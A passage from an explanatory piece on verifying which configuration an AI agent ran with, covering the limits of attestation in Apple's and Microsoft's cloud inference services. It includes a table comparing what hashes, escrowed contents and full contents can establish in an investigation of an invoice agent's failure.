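The system has several limits as a configuration record:

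- Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new log entry. Until then, researchers have a hash without the contents.
- Apple designs the chips, signs the code and runs the servers. An independent observer monitors the checks on new hardware, but users still have to trust the company a good deal.
- The prompt, the choice of model and the inference settings arrive with each request, so the log of code doesn't cover them.
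- Apple deletes the request after answering it, and the servers have no general-purpose logging.

The last of these protects users' privacy but would defeat an investigation that depended on Apple's records. If the invoice agent had run on such servers, an outsider could establish which software handled its requests, but Apple would have no copy of the prompt to give investigators. Microsoft's Confidential AI Inferencing service on Azure is closer to what an investigator needs. According to Bicakci, the service's public policy specifies the approved versions of the system prompt, the model and the serving software.

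An agent developer can't add attestation to somebody else's model. Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation needs the provider's cooperation and a good deal of engineering. It also doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

### What each arrangement can answer

The software firm could give the furniture maker only hashes, hashes with the contents deposited with a neutral party, or the contents themselves. The table covers the case where the hashed configuration is the one that ran.

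| Question | Hash alone | Hash, with contents in escrow | Full contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the configuration change? | Yes, if the firm encoded both versions the same way and hashed the date separately | Yes | Yes, if she has both versions |
| Which part changed? | Only if the firm hashed the parts separately | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the version that somebody audited? | Yes, if the auditor kept its hash | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the auditor kept a copy or a hash |
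| What did it say? | No, apart from values that somebody can guess | Yes, for the people the agreement allows to read it | Yes |
| Did it cause the failure? | No | Only if those people can also rerun the agent | Not by reading alone, but reruns can show it |

A hash is most useful for the audit question. It is even more convenient there than the full text, because the finance director would otherwise have to compare 64 KB of text.

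Matching hashes can also help find the cause by making some explanations unlikely. If all eight parts had matched, the investigator could have stopped looking for a change in the configuration and turned to the model, the slow bank or chance. Hashes that differ help much less, because the furniture maker can't check what the firm says about the change.

Escrow solves that problem, and the hash makes escrow more reliable. If the log for March 3 contains a commitment, the neutral party can recompute it from the deposited text and random value. A match shows that the deposit is the text the log refers to. If the two differ, the firm has to explain why. The furniture maker should receive the commitment on the day of the run, because a firm that waited until April could compute one from any text it liked.

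An expert with access to the deposit would still need to rerun the agent to establish the cause, so the deposit has to include the scaffold's code as well as the prompts.
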